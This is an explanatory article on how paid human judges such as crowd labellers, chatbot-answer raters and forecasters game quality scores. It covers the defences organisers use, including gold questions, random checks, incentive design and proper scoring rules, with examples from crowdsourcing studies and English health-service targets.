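# Gaming the score in paid judgement tasks, and the defences against it

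## What a scored judgement task is and why its score can be gamed

In a scored judgement task, people judge a set of items and earn pay, a rank or further work according to how well they seem to have judged. The items may be photographs to label, chatbot answers to rate, student essays to grade, or questions about next year's inflation. The *judge* is the person who gives the judgements, who may be called a worker, annotator, rater, grader or forecaster depending on the setting. The *organiser* sets the task, pays the judges and uses their judgements.

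The organiser wants the *ground truth*, which is the correct answer to an item, whether or not anyone knows it yet. Nobody knows it for most items, which is usually why the organiser hired judges. The organiser therefore has to base a judge's pay, rank or continued work on a *score*, a measured quantity that stands in for the truth. *Gaming* means raising that score in ways that do not make the judgements more accurate.

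### How a task runs

Much of this work passes through crowdsourcing platforms, websites that offer small paid tasks to large numbers of people. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual process. The organiser publishes a task, judges send back answers, and the organiser or the platform checks the answers and may base the reward on their quality. The organiser needs this check because they know little about the judges' skills or motives.

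Appen, a data-labelling company, checks judges on its platform mainly with *gold questions*, items whose answers the organiser already knows. According to Appen's *Quality Management*, a judge must first pass a quiz made up only of gold questions. The judge then works through pages of ordinary items, each page with one hidden gold question. If the judge's accuracy on gold questions drops below a minimum, the platform removes the judge, throws out their answers and has somebody else redo the items.

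Other settings have the same structure but differ in the details. People who rate chatbot answers for the platform DataAnnotation compare outputs and flag factual errors. According to DataAnnotation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they join projects based on their expertise and performance, so a good record brings more work. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge decides which is right; an experimenter who holds the correct answer can pay for each right verdict. In peer grading, students mark one another's essays, and the teacher may score each marker against the teacher's own marks on a few essays or against other students' marks. A forecaster states how probable an event is, and the organiser has to wait, sometimes for years, until the event happens or fails to happen to score the forecast.

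### Why the organiser needs a score

A plain wage is not enough to secure careful work, because the organiser cannot see how carefully a judge reads each item. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats the rating of chatbot answers as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for effort that the payer cannot observe. The company announces a payment scheme, and the judge then chooses how hard to work. The company sees only the judge's ratings, so it checks a sample of them and adds a bonus to the base wage if the sample passes a test.

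Liu and colleagues give two reasons why the problem is worse when people rate language. People differ in which of two answers they prefer, so an odd rating may come from carelessness or from taste. The company also cannot trace a poor chatbot back to a poor judge, because the training data mix many people's work with material from AI systems.

One version of their model has a judge who attends fully to some items and answers the others at random. Adapted to items with two options and one correct answer, it gives a simple formula. If the judge attends to a share *e* of the items and is right with probability *a* when attending, the expected accuracy is

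*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × ½.

A judge who is right 90% of the time when reading properly, but who reads only half the items and guesses between two answers on the rest, scores 0.45 + 0.25 = 70%. Another judge who reads every item but finds the work hard may also score 70%. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a judge needs a reason to work or more training.

### Where the score departs from the truth

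An organiser who checked every answer would have to do the whole job again, so most answers go unchecked. *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues, 2015) shows how much a light check can miss. It reports a survey of 1,000 paid crowd workers, which had 34 questions and used two simple test questions as the check. Of the 568 people who passed both, 233 (41%) still gave inadequate answers elsewhere. Most of the 233 had committed only minor faults; about 65% had broken an instruction, for instance by listing fewer keywords than the question asked for. The survey paid everyone the same 20 cents and ran with the platform's other quality controls switched off, so the 41% figure describes a nearly undefended task and does not carry over to a well-guarded one.

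The answer key can be wrong. When many judges fail the entry quiz, Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises the organiser to check the gold questions first, since they may have acceptable answers that the organiser missed. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* gives the example of rating the mood of a tweet, which one person may call "slightly positive" and another "highly positive". A fair key accepts both. If too many judges miss and contest the gold questions, the platform pauses the job. A faulty key does more harm than a little noise because it takes points from judges who give the right answer, which encourages them to guess what the organiser believes instead.

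Organisers who have no answer key often compare the judges with one another. Agreement is easy to measure, but judges can agree and still be wrong. Three judges who answer "yes" to every item without reading any agree perfectly, but they are wrong on half the items if the correct answer to half is "no". Agreement produced by a rule that ignores the items is *uninformative agreement*. Honest judges can also agree on a wrong answer, for example when a blurred photograph misleads them all in the same way.

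### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known laws, both older than crowdsourcing, describe what happens to a measure under pressure. In the early 1970s, central banks began to guide policy by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, but the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart had this in mind when he said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its more familiar wording in 1997, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

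The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people base decisions on a social statistic, such as a crime rate or a school test score, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's, and that wider use of Goodhart's law has perhaps made its meaning ambiguous.

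Goodhart's law implies that accuracy on gold questions may predict accuracy on ordinary items very well in an unpaid trial, then stop predicting it once money depends on the gold questions. The second half of Campbell's law implies that the judging itself may also get worse, because judges may divert attention from the ordinary items to spotting gold questions. Neither law includes an estimate of how much gaming to expect. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes his law as a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation.

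### Error, low effort, gaming, fraud and sabotage

Bad answers have several causes, and a remedy that works on one can be useless or unfair applied to another.

An honest error is a wrong answer from a judge who was trying to get it right. Gadiraju and colleagues found that a little over 6% of workers followed the instructions and gave valid answers but got a test question wrong, probably because their attention lapsed. Clearer instructions and a second chance suit these workers, and expelling them loses the organiser good answers.

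Low effort means giving the items less care than they need. Lavee, Kotlerman and colleagues at IBM Research wanted judges to pick out the claims in debate speeches several minutes long, and feared that people would only skim the text before answering. Someone who skims does nothing to protect their score and just hopes it holds up. Paying more for careful work may help, and so may making the task less tedious to do properly. The IBM team redesigned their task to make it less tedious.

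A judge who games the task aims at the score itself. Su Lab (2015), a research group, used the platform CrowdFlower, which Appen later acquired, to ask whether passages of text stated that a chemical contributes to a disease. The job had 1,063 items, 52 gold questions and a pass mark of 70%. Five judges answered all 52 gold questions and got between 87% and 98% of them right. Each of the five also answered 230 ordinary items, giving the same answer every time. Their median times were between 6 and 14 seconds an item, while the lab expected anyone who read the text to take at least 20. It is hard to see how they could have done this without some way of telling the gold questions apart. At 24 cents a page, the work came to about $11 each. A higher pass mark would have done little to stop them, since four of the five scored above 94%.

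Outright fraud is deception about who did the work or whether anyone did it. The market research firms Op4G and Slice sold survey data from people they called "ants", who posed as genuine survey takers for a small fee. According to *Third Man Pleads Guilty for Role in $10 Million International Fraudulent Market*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, the conspirators told the ants how to answer screening questions and how long to spend on a survey, and encouraged them to disguise their internet addresses. Between 2014 and early 2025, the firms billed clients more than $10 million for tainted work.

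Researchers were among those clients. According to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026), a journal retracted a 2023 study on social media and young adults with cancer after its authors lost confidence in their conclusions. The psychologist David Victorson discarded a whole data set from a mindfulness project and collected the data again, and the main findings held. The firms had often mixed real answers with false ones, and an FBI agent told Victorson there was no way to know how badly his data were affected. Here the supplier ran the deception, so an organiser who left quality control to the supplier had no protection. A whistleblower inside the company exposed the scheme. Against such fraud, the organiser needs identity checks, contracts, some independent access to respondents and, ultimately, the law.

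A saboteur wants the result to be wrong or slanted a certain way, and may not care about the pay. On Digg, a website that ranked news stories by its readers' votes, attackers voted to distort the ranking. Bonuses have little effect on such people, who may judge the gold questions honestly to keep the job and then give false judgements on other questions. Daniel and colleagues cite many studies that found existing platforms poorly equipped to defend against cheating and manipulated outputs, though their survey dates from 2018. Limiting each judge's influence on the result protects against sabotage better than adjusting the pay.

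These distinctions concern motives as well as conduct, and motives are hard to establish. The five experts who sorted the survey takers for Gadiraju and colleagues agreed closely on who had behaved in which way (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the researchers warn that nobody can learn a person's real intentions from the answers alone. A row of identical answers may come from a script, a bored judge, or someone who misread the instructions. An organiser can often discard the answers on that evidence, but needs more evidence before accusing anyone.

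### A worked example

An example job has 2,000 ordinary items with two options each, such as "Does this answer contain a factual error, yes or no?" Three judges answer every item, and the majority decides. The organiser adds 100 gold questions and sets the pass mark at 70%. The layout follows Appen, which reports that most jobs have 50 to 100 gold questions. Appen's cost example puts nine ordinary items and one gold question on a page.

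| Feature of the job | Value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 2,000, two options each |
| Judges per item | 3, which makes 6,000 ordinary answers |
| Gold questions | 100, on top of the 2,000 |
| Entry quiz | 10 gold questions |
| Each page after the quiz | 9 ordinary items and 1 gold question |
| Pass mark | 70% of gold questions right, in the quiz and afterwards |

No judge sees the same gold question twice. The quiz uses 10 of the 100 gold questions, so one judge can complete at most 90 pages, or 810 ordinary items. The organiser needs 6,000 ordinary answers, which fill about 670 pages and require at least eight judges. By the end, a typical gold question has an *exposure* (the number of times judges have seen it) of six or seven, not counting the quizzes.

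The pass mark is lenient. Someone who flips a coin has about a 17% chance of getting at least seven of the ten quiz questions right, though a guesser who passes will probably drop below 70% before long. If all three judges on an item have accuracy *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Over 2,000 items, that gives 1,944 correct (97.2%) for judges with 90% accuracy and 1,568 (78.4%) for judges at the 70% pass mark.

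Now suppose one of the three judges on every item has obtained the gold answers. That judge answers every gold question correctly and flips a coin on everything else, while the other two are right 90% of the time. The majority is then right on 90% of items, the same as one careful judge working alone, and the organiser ends up with 144 more wrong answers than with three careful judges.

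## Listing the ways to earn the score without judging well

Getting hold of the gold answers takes some effort, but other ways of passing a check without doing the work take almost none. An organiser can find many of these before launch by reading the draft task as someone who only wants the money would.

### Pricing a draft task

The organiser should first write down exactly what earns money. "We pay for accuracy" is too vague to examine. For the example job, a usable statement would be "A judge earns $1 for each page of ten items if at least 70% of their answers to gold questions match the key." The statement should also cover bonuses, time limits, the right to skip an item and the penalty for failing, because each changes what earns money.

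The next step is to find the behaviour that meets those terms with the least effort and work out what it earns. Suppose most of the chatbot answers in the job contain no factual error, so that "no" is the right answer to 80 of the 100 gold questions. A careful judge who spends 30 seconds on each item earns $90 for the maximum of 90 pages, which takes seven and a half hours. Somebody who answers "no" every time never finds an error, but passes the ten-question quiz nearly nine times in ten and then averages about 80% on the gold questions. At three seconds an item, that person earns the same $90 in 45 minutes.

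If the organiser rewrites the gold questions so that half have the answer "yes", the same behaviour averages 50% and soon fails. Some other behaviour now takes the least effort, so the organiser has to work out the effort each one takes in the revised task. It helps to give the draft task to a few people and pay them to earn as much as they can without reading the items.

How much a judge loses by a behaviour also depends on who the judge is. *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys* (Clifford and Jerit, 2016) asked people in ten surveys whether they had looked up answers to factual questions. Between 24% and 41% of students admitted it, compared with 14% of university staff and 4% to 7% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task. A Turk worker who stops to search loses earnings from the next task, while a student loses very little.

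The Turk workers might have lied about looking up answers for fear of losing their pay. To test this, Clifford and Jerit had some of them promise not to look anything up. These workers scored about the same on the quiz as the others, which suggests that few had been looking up answers. However, the surveys did not test a reward for correct answers, and a large enough reward could make searching worth their time.

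### The common label and the easy item

Judges can score well by always giving the most common answer when the score is plain accuracy and one answer is right much more often than the others. The signs are long runs of one answer and an accuracy close to that answer's share of the gold questions. An organiser who cannot balance the gold questions can calculate accuracy separately for items where "yes" is right and items where "no" is right, then average the two. A judge who always says "no" gets 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, which averages to 50% regardless of how many items are in each group.

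Choosing easy items is harder to detect because every answer may be honest. A judge who is right on 95% of the easy half of a job and 65% of the hard half has an accuracy of 80%. Skipping the hard half raises that to 95%, though the judge has not become any better at judging. The hard items, often the ones the organiser most needed people to judge, are left to other judges or go unanswered. Letting judges skip items without penalty encourages this, as does scoring all items as equally difficult.

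Surgeons may face a similar temptation. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates makes some surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who may have the most to gain. Death rates are only about 2%, so one extra death sharply changes a surgeon's annual figures, and statistical adjustment for risk does not solve the problem. The remedy is easier in a labelling job, where the organiser can assign items at random, allow an "I can't tell" answer, and count how often each judge uses it.

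### Trading care for speed

Pay per item rewards speed directly. In the example job, a judge who spends 30 seconds on each item earns $12 an hour. Cutting that to 15 seconds raises the pay to $24 an hour, and if the judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 78%, it is still well above the pass mark. If all three judges on every item do this, the majority is right on about 1,752 of the 2,000 items instead of 1,944.

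Bevan and Hood call this kind of response a threshold effect. A pass mark encourages people below it to improve, but gives those above it a reason to let their work slip down to the mark. They also describe a ratchet effect, which occurs when the person in charge bases the next target on the last result. Soviet factory managers had good reason not to beat the plan by much, because their next plan would be higher. Similarly, an organiser who sets next month's time limit from this month's speeds gives quick, careful judges a reason to slow down.

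Much of the cruder rushing is easy to spot. Among the 432 people who failed at least one test question in the survey by Gadiraju and colleagues, nearly 60% were "fast deceivers", who typed gibberish or pasted the survey's title into unrelated answer boxes. A smaller group, the "smart deceivers", took longer and kept to the required format, entering lists such as "one, two, three" when asked for keywords. Requiring a certain number of words or a minimum time on the page catches fast deceivers, but smart deceivers can learn from the rule what to imitate.

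Organisers sometimes make raters hurry. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the trade union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. Among workers who were given an average estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to complete the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not had enough training. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure whether longer limits would have produced better ratings. Still, a rater who keeps to a limit that is too short is doing what the organiser asked, so it would be unfair to treat the poor answers as cheating. The organiser can avoid the problem by timing a few careful people on the real items before setting any limit.

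### The multitask result

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom explained why paying for one part of a job can damage the rest. Their argument also applies to judgement tasks.

1. The job has a part that the organiser can measure, such as the number of items finished, and a part that the organiser cannot, such as how carefully the judge reads.
2. The judge has a limited amount of attention to give, and a minute spent on either part is equally tiring.
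3. A bonus for the measured part makes a minute there worth more to the judge than a minute of careful reading.
4. The judge therefore moves minutes from reading to finishing items. If nothing but the bonus distinguishes the two, all the minutes move.
5. If the organiser needs some of both, the bonus can leave them worse off than a flat wage would.

The last step relies on people doing some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a worker is happy to work up to a certain point and will divide that time as the employer asks. In their example, a builder is remodelling a home. The owner can easily measure whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. Any bonus for finishing on time draws the builder's attention away from detail altogether, so the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the builder does not mind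 financial risk.

Often a job lies between the extremes, and time spent on one part takes only some time from the other. For a worker who does not mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus then simplifies to

bonus per hour = *B*₁ − *s* × *B*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value to the organiser of an extra hour on the measured part, and *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured part. The number *s* is how many hours the worker takes away from the unmeasured part for each hour they add to the measured part. If *B*₁ is $12, *B*₂ is $20 and *s* is 0.5, the best bonus is $2 an hour, a sixth of *B*₁. If *s* is 0.6, the best bonus is zero. If effort on one part makes the other easier, *s* is negative and the best bonus is higher than *B*₁. Noise in the measurement makes the best bonus smaller for workers who dislike risk.

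If judges can recognise the gold questions, a large bonus for accuracy on them draws attention away from the ordinary items, which the organiser needs judged but does not measure. This conflict disappears if judges cannot tell the two apart, because they then have to read every item carefully to be sure of reading the gold questions carefully. The size of bonus an organiser can safely pay therefore depends on how well they have hidden the gold questions.

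Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe remedies that do not add another bonus. An organiser can encourage careful reading by dropping a reward for speed, since people who read carefully earn less of it. The organiser can also split the job, giving the easily measured work to some people on strong incentives and the rest to others on a flat wage. In a rating project, one group might earn a bonus for yes-or-no labels while another receives a fixed fee for written explanations.

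### English hospital and ambulance targets

England's National Health Service put something close to the multitask theory into practice in the early 2000s, when the government began publishing yearly star ratings for health service organisations. Each organisation received one summary score based on about 50 targets, a few of which counted as key. A poor rating brought public embarrassment, and managers could lose their jobs over it. Bevan and Hood compared the reported results with inspections, audits and patient surveys up to 2004.

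The reported results improved a great deal. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After it became a key target for the star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%. Bevan and Hamblin (2009) point out in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that the other UK countries shared the target, but only England made it part of a ranking. Waiting lists followed a similar pattern. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

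Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of calls falls unevenly as response times get longer. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few calls just after it. The share of emergency calls that a service classed as life-threatening also ranged from under 10% to over 50%, so the services were hardly measuring the same thing.

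Hospital emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that they did so for 96% of patients, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they were dealt with in that time. The gap shows how much an independent source can differ from a score that the scored organisation supplies, but it does not measure cheating, because patients may misremember how long they waited.

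The worst harm that Bevan and Hood report occurred at a large hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and the true number is probably higher. When judges can recognise the gold questions, the ordinary items are unmeasured in the same way as those follow-up appointments.

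In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures. Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody had audited the data systematically. They argue that many people who game a target share its aims and do so when they have a reason and an opportunity, so gaming does not come only from bad people. Honest managers learn that they lose out by not gaming. An organiser should expect the same of judges who see careless colleagues earning more.

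### Looking answers up

Looking things up is often the job itself, as when someone checks a chatbot's answer for factual errors, and cash bonuses can help. When 3,999 people judged whether social media posts were scientifically valid, Ronzani (2024) found that cash bonuses improved their accuracy more than the other incentives in the experiment. Looking things up becomes gaming when the organiser wants to know what the judge already knows or thinks, or when the answers to the test items are online and the answers to the ordinary items are not.

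*Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs* (Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2019) describes a German online survey experiment in which 3,696 people estimated average public spending per school student and average earnings with and without a university degree. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group a reward worth about 33 euro cents for a roughly correct answer. The spending figure was easy to find online because the national statistics office publishes it, but the earnings figures were hard to find because the researchers had calculated them for the study.

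The reward made the spending answers more accurate but not the earnings answers, although people took longer over both. Those who could earn the reward also gave figures from the top of the search results more often. In a new sample of more than 4,000 people, the researchers offered no reward but encouraged some of them to use a search engine, which improved the spending answers by about as much. Nobody watched the respondents' screens, so the searching is an inference, though a strong one. If the spending question had been a gold question and the earnings questions ordinary items, the reward would have raised the judges' scores without improving the answers the organiser needed.

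The finding casts some doubt on Prior and Lupia's earlier result in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*. They surveyed more than 1,200 Americans and found that paying for correct answers or allowing extra time raised the number of correct answers by 11% to 24%. The payment was $1 for each correct answer, with a limit of one minute per question. In *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys*, DeBell points out that the money may have led people to look up answers instead of thinking harder.

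Looking up answers also changes what a score measures. Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) told some students that they could search during a political quiz and asked others to agree not to. In the first of their two experiments, 69% of those allowed to search did so, compared with 20% of those asked not to. They found that finding an answer depends on how much effort a person puts into the survey, while remembering it goes with an interest in politics. An organiser who picks judges by such a quiz may therefore select diligent searchers instead of experts.

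Clifford and Jerit tested several ways to discourage looking up answers among 845 students. With only the standard introduction, 41% admitted to looking something up. A sympathetic request not to do so cut this to 22%, a 30-second timer cut it to 16%, and asking students to commit to answering without help cut it to under 10%. The timer suited the problem poorly because the typical student who looked things up took only 27 seconds a question, and a limit short enough to stop them would also have cut off honest students.

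People who break a promise not to look up answers may also deny it, so these admissions probably understate how often it happens. DeBell used catch questions, which are so obscure that anyone who answers correctly has almost certainly looked up the answer, and found that many people who searched would not admit it. Combining firm instructions, a promise and a reminder to anyone caught searching cut the share of respondents who looked up answers to 3%. It is unclear whether a promise would work as well if people earned a cash bonus for every right answer. For paid work, it is safer to write gold questions whose answers are not online.

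### Predicting the checker and copying other judges

A judge who is scored on agreement with a checker does best by predicting what the checker will say. Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, can face this problem if their "accuracy" is the share of their decisions that an auditor agrees with. Suppose auditors misapply a rule by removing a certain kind of joke, which makes up 10% of the posts they check. A moderator who judges every post correctly scores 90%, and would lose the job if the target were 95%. Copying the auditors' mistake would raise the score to 100%.

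The first defence is to have a second auditor judge some of the same posts without seeing the first auditor's decisions. If the auditors often disagree, their agreement with a moderator is weak evidence that the moderator judges well. Moderators also need a way to contest an auditor's decision, and a successful challenge should change the answer key as well as the moderator's score.

Vague standards make this kind of guessing more likely. AWU-CWA and TechEquity list unclear evaluation metrics among the ways data workers lack control over their work. In an account excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes being hired for and dismissed from seven AI training projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Her access vanished with no message or explanation. Mercor, responding to the article's details, said it tries to give as much notice as possible when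 projects change. This is one person's experience, and a project can end for reasons unrelated to anyone's ratings. But a rater who never learns why the work stopped cannot correct a real fault, and may reasonably decide it is safest to give the answers that seem least likely to upset a reviewer.

Judges can gain by copying each other when the score rewards agreement, or when they can see or share answers before submitting their own. Two careful judges who are each right 90% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, agree on 82% of items with two options. If one copies the other, they agree on every item, which looks like an improvement to an organiser who tracks agreement but makes the results less accurate. With three judges per item, the copied answer always has a majority, so the result is only as accurate as one judge. The same thing can happen without any contact if judges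 paste in the output of the same chatbot. Organisers can make direct copying harder by hiding other people's answers until a judge has submitted, and by showing each judge the items in a different order.

### Taking care only when watched

A check that comes at a predictable time or place encourages care only at that time or place. According to British Medical Association surveys that Bevan and Hood cite, many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waiting times. Similarly, if an entry quiz is the only check, judges can work carefully on the quiz and carelessly afterwards. If gold questions always come first on the page or look different from the rest, judges can answer only those carefully.

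Gadiraju and colleagues found that many people in their survey began with acceptable answers and then stopped giving them. Among those who passed both test questions but later gave bad answers, nearly 60% first did so at the fourth of seven open-ended questions, where the survey began a second round of questions about past tasks. Everyone saw the questions in the same order, so boredom, a harder question or a deliberate decision to stop trying could each explain the change. A check on only the first three answers would have missed the people who first gave a bad answer at the fourth.

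Bevan and Hood recommend making the monitoring uncertain while keeping its rules public. They compare it to speed cameras, where drivers may know a camera's location but not whether it is switched on. In a judgement task, the organiser would tell judges what counts as a good answer and that a random share of their work is checked, but not which items. Random checks cost the organiser no more than predictable ones, and judges can't tell when they could stop reading without being caught.

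| Behaviour | What invites it | First defence |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common label | Plain accuracy on items where one answer dominates | Balance the gold questions, or average the accuracy for each label |
| Choosing easy items | Free skipping, with every item counting equally | Assign items at random and track skips |
| Trading care for speed | Pay per item, a low pass mark or a tight time limit | Time careful people first, then set pay and limits |
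| Looking up test answers | Gold questions with answers online | Write new gold questions |
| Predicting the checker | A score based on one person's opinion | Have a second checker judge the same items blind |
| Copying other judges | Pay for agreement, or answers visible before submission | Hide answers and vary the order of items |
| Taking care only when watched | Checks at a predictable time or place | Check at random throughout the job |

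## Setting the payment rule

Random checks encourage careful judging only if a judge expects to earn more by taking care. An organiser can work this out before launch from the check rate, the size of the bonus, the accuracy that care adds and the effort it requires.

### When care pays for itself

Suppose the organiser checks a random share of a judge's answers and pays a bonus for each checked answer that is right. Extra care on an item then pays for itself if

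check rate × bonus × gain in accuracy ≥ cost of the extra effort.

Suppose 60 more seconds on an item raise a judge's accuracy from 60% to 85%, a gain of 0.25, and the judge values their time at $18 an hour. The 60 seconds cost the judge $0.30. If the organiser checks one item in ten, the bonus for each correct checked answer must be at least 0.30 ÷ (0.10 × 0.25) = $12. If the organiser checks every item, $1.20 is enough.

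Checking more does not reduce what the organiser pays on average. A careful judge expects 0.10 × $12 × 0.85 = $1.02 an item with the large, rare bonus, and 1 × $1.20 × 0.85 = $1.02 with the small, certain one. The two bonuses differ in how much luck affects a judge's pay, shown in the last column below as a standard deviation over 100 items.

| Items checked out of 100 | Smallest bonus that works | Average bonuses, careful judge | Average bonuses, careless judge | Typical swing, careful judge |
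|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $12.00 | $102 | $72 | $14 |
| 25 | $4.80 | $102 | $72 | $9 |
| 100 | $1.20 | $102 | $72 | $4 |

Using only a few checks with very large bonuses saves money on checking, but it makes judges' pay riskier, and people who dislike risk want higher pay for bearing it. A mistake in the answer key also costs an honest judge $12 instead of $1.20. Judges must also believe that the organiser will really pay.

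Another problem in the table is that the organiser pays $102 in bonuses to obtain $30 worth of effort, because a careless judge collects $72 anyway. Fines for wrong answers would be cheaper, but crowdsourcing platforms let organisers add payments and not impose penalties (Shah and Zhou, *Double or Nothing*, 2014). The organiser can instead count the expected bonus as part of the wage and lower the fixed part, though not so far that an unlucky judge earns too little for the hours worked.

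The threat of removal from the job can replace a bonus. In the example job, reading properly takes a judge 27 seconds longer per item than guessing. At $12 an hour, that extra time is worth 90 cents a page, and it raises the chance of getting the page's one gold question right from 50% to 90%. A bonus on that question would have to be $2.25 to cover the effort, but the whole page pays $1. Judges have a reason to read only because they would lose the remaining pages if they failed. That incentive weakens as fewer pages remain, unless good work also leads to the next job.

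All this assumes that judges cannot recognise the checked items, since otherwise the check rate on everything else is zero.

### Experiments on pay and quality

Raising the rate for every item, right or wrong, does not affect the effort condition, because a careless judge earns the higher rate too. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts tested higher rates in two experiments on Mechanical Turk. Higher pay led people to do more tasks but not to do them better. People on higher pay also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money did not motivate them. But paying by quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

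*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for a content-analysis task. Most had weak effects, but accuracy improved when workers could earn money and also had to think about how other people would answer. The difficulty of the questions also affected the results considerably, so an organiser should not expect an incentive to make up for a hard or confusing task.

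In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues studied when a bonus for good work helps. Bonuses improved quality on some Mechanical Turk tasks and not on others. They concluded that bonuses help only when a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people who try harder produce better work. For other tasks, the gain in accuracy in the effort condition is zero. Where bonuses did help, they had to be large enough for workers to notice, but the exact standard for earning one mattered little.

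Ronzani's more recent finding on cash bonuses fits this pattern, because someone who puts more effort into judging a scientific claim can look up the evidence. Liu and colleagues' test of gold questions does not show how well bonuses work, because every judge in it could earn one.

Given these results, the organiser could run a cheap test before spending anything on bonuses, by paying a few people a flat fee to take twice as long over a sample of items with known answers. If their accuracy hardly rises, the bonus money is better spent on clearer instructions or training.

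### Paying for stated confidence

A bonus for right answers reveals which option a judge prefers but not how sure they are. Organisers often want to know both. In forecasting, the answer is itself a probability, and in labelling, an organiser who knows which labels are doubtful can send those items to more judges.

Under the obvious payment rule, judges earn the most on average by claiming certainty about anything they think more likely than not. The rule is linear, meaning it pays in proportion to the probability a judge gave to the actual outcome. A judge who reports a 70% chance that an answer contains an error gets 70 cents if it does and 30 cents if it does not. If the judge believes 70%, that report earns 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = $0.58 on average, while a report of 100% earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = $0.70.

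A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which a judge who maximises expected pay does best by stating their true probability. As Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues recount in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s. The most common is the quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score. If *y* is the reported probability, and *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the payment is

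1 − (*y* − *x*)².

A judge who believes the probability is *p* and reports *y* expects to be paid 1 − *p*(1 − *y*)² − (1 − *p*)*y*². The slope with respect to *y* is 2(*p* − *y*), which is positive when the report is below the belief and negative when it is above, so the best report is *y* = *p*. A judge whose belief is 70% expects 0.79 from reporting 70% and 0.70 from reporting 100%.

The logarithmic rule pays ln *y* if the event happens and ln(1 − *y*) if it does not. The slope of the expected payment is *p*/*y* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *y*), which is also zero at *y* = *p*. The table shows the expected payment for different reports when the judge believes the event has a 70% chance of happening.

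| Report | Linear rule | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | minus infinity |

The logarithmic rule has no lower limit, so a judge who claims certainty and is wrong owes an infinite amount. The organiser can keep all payments positive by restricting reports to between 1% and 99% and adding about 4.61 to every score.

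Proper rules can disagree about who is the better judge. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 70%, which one forecaster puts at 90% and another at 51%. The quadratic rule gives the second forecaster the higher expected score, while the spherical rule, which is also proper, gives it to the first. The organiser should therefore choose the rule before seeing any forecasts, based on which mistakes matter most.

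A rule under which judges score best by reporting their true confidence may still do little to reward effort. A judge who says 50% to everything earns 0.75 under the quadratic rule without reading anything. If extra care raises a judge's justified confidence from 60% to 85%, the expected score rises only from 0.76 to 0.87. To cover 30 cents of effort when 10% of items are checked, the organiser has to multiply the score by about $27, compared with the $12 bonus for a plain right answer. The average payment to a careful judge more than doubles, from $1.02 to $2.33 an item. Paying for confidence this way makes sense only if the organiser will use the probabilities.

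### When explaining the rule makes reports worse

Small lies cost very little under the quadratic rule. The expected loss is the square of the misstatement, so a judge who believes 70% and reports 80% loses 0.01 on average. In early experiments with the rule, people gave reports too close to 50%. Researchers came to blame a dislike of risk, since a report near 50% makes the payment less uncertain. The *binarized scoring rule* addresses this by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should then report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

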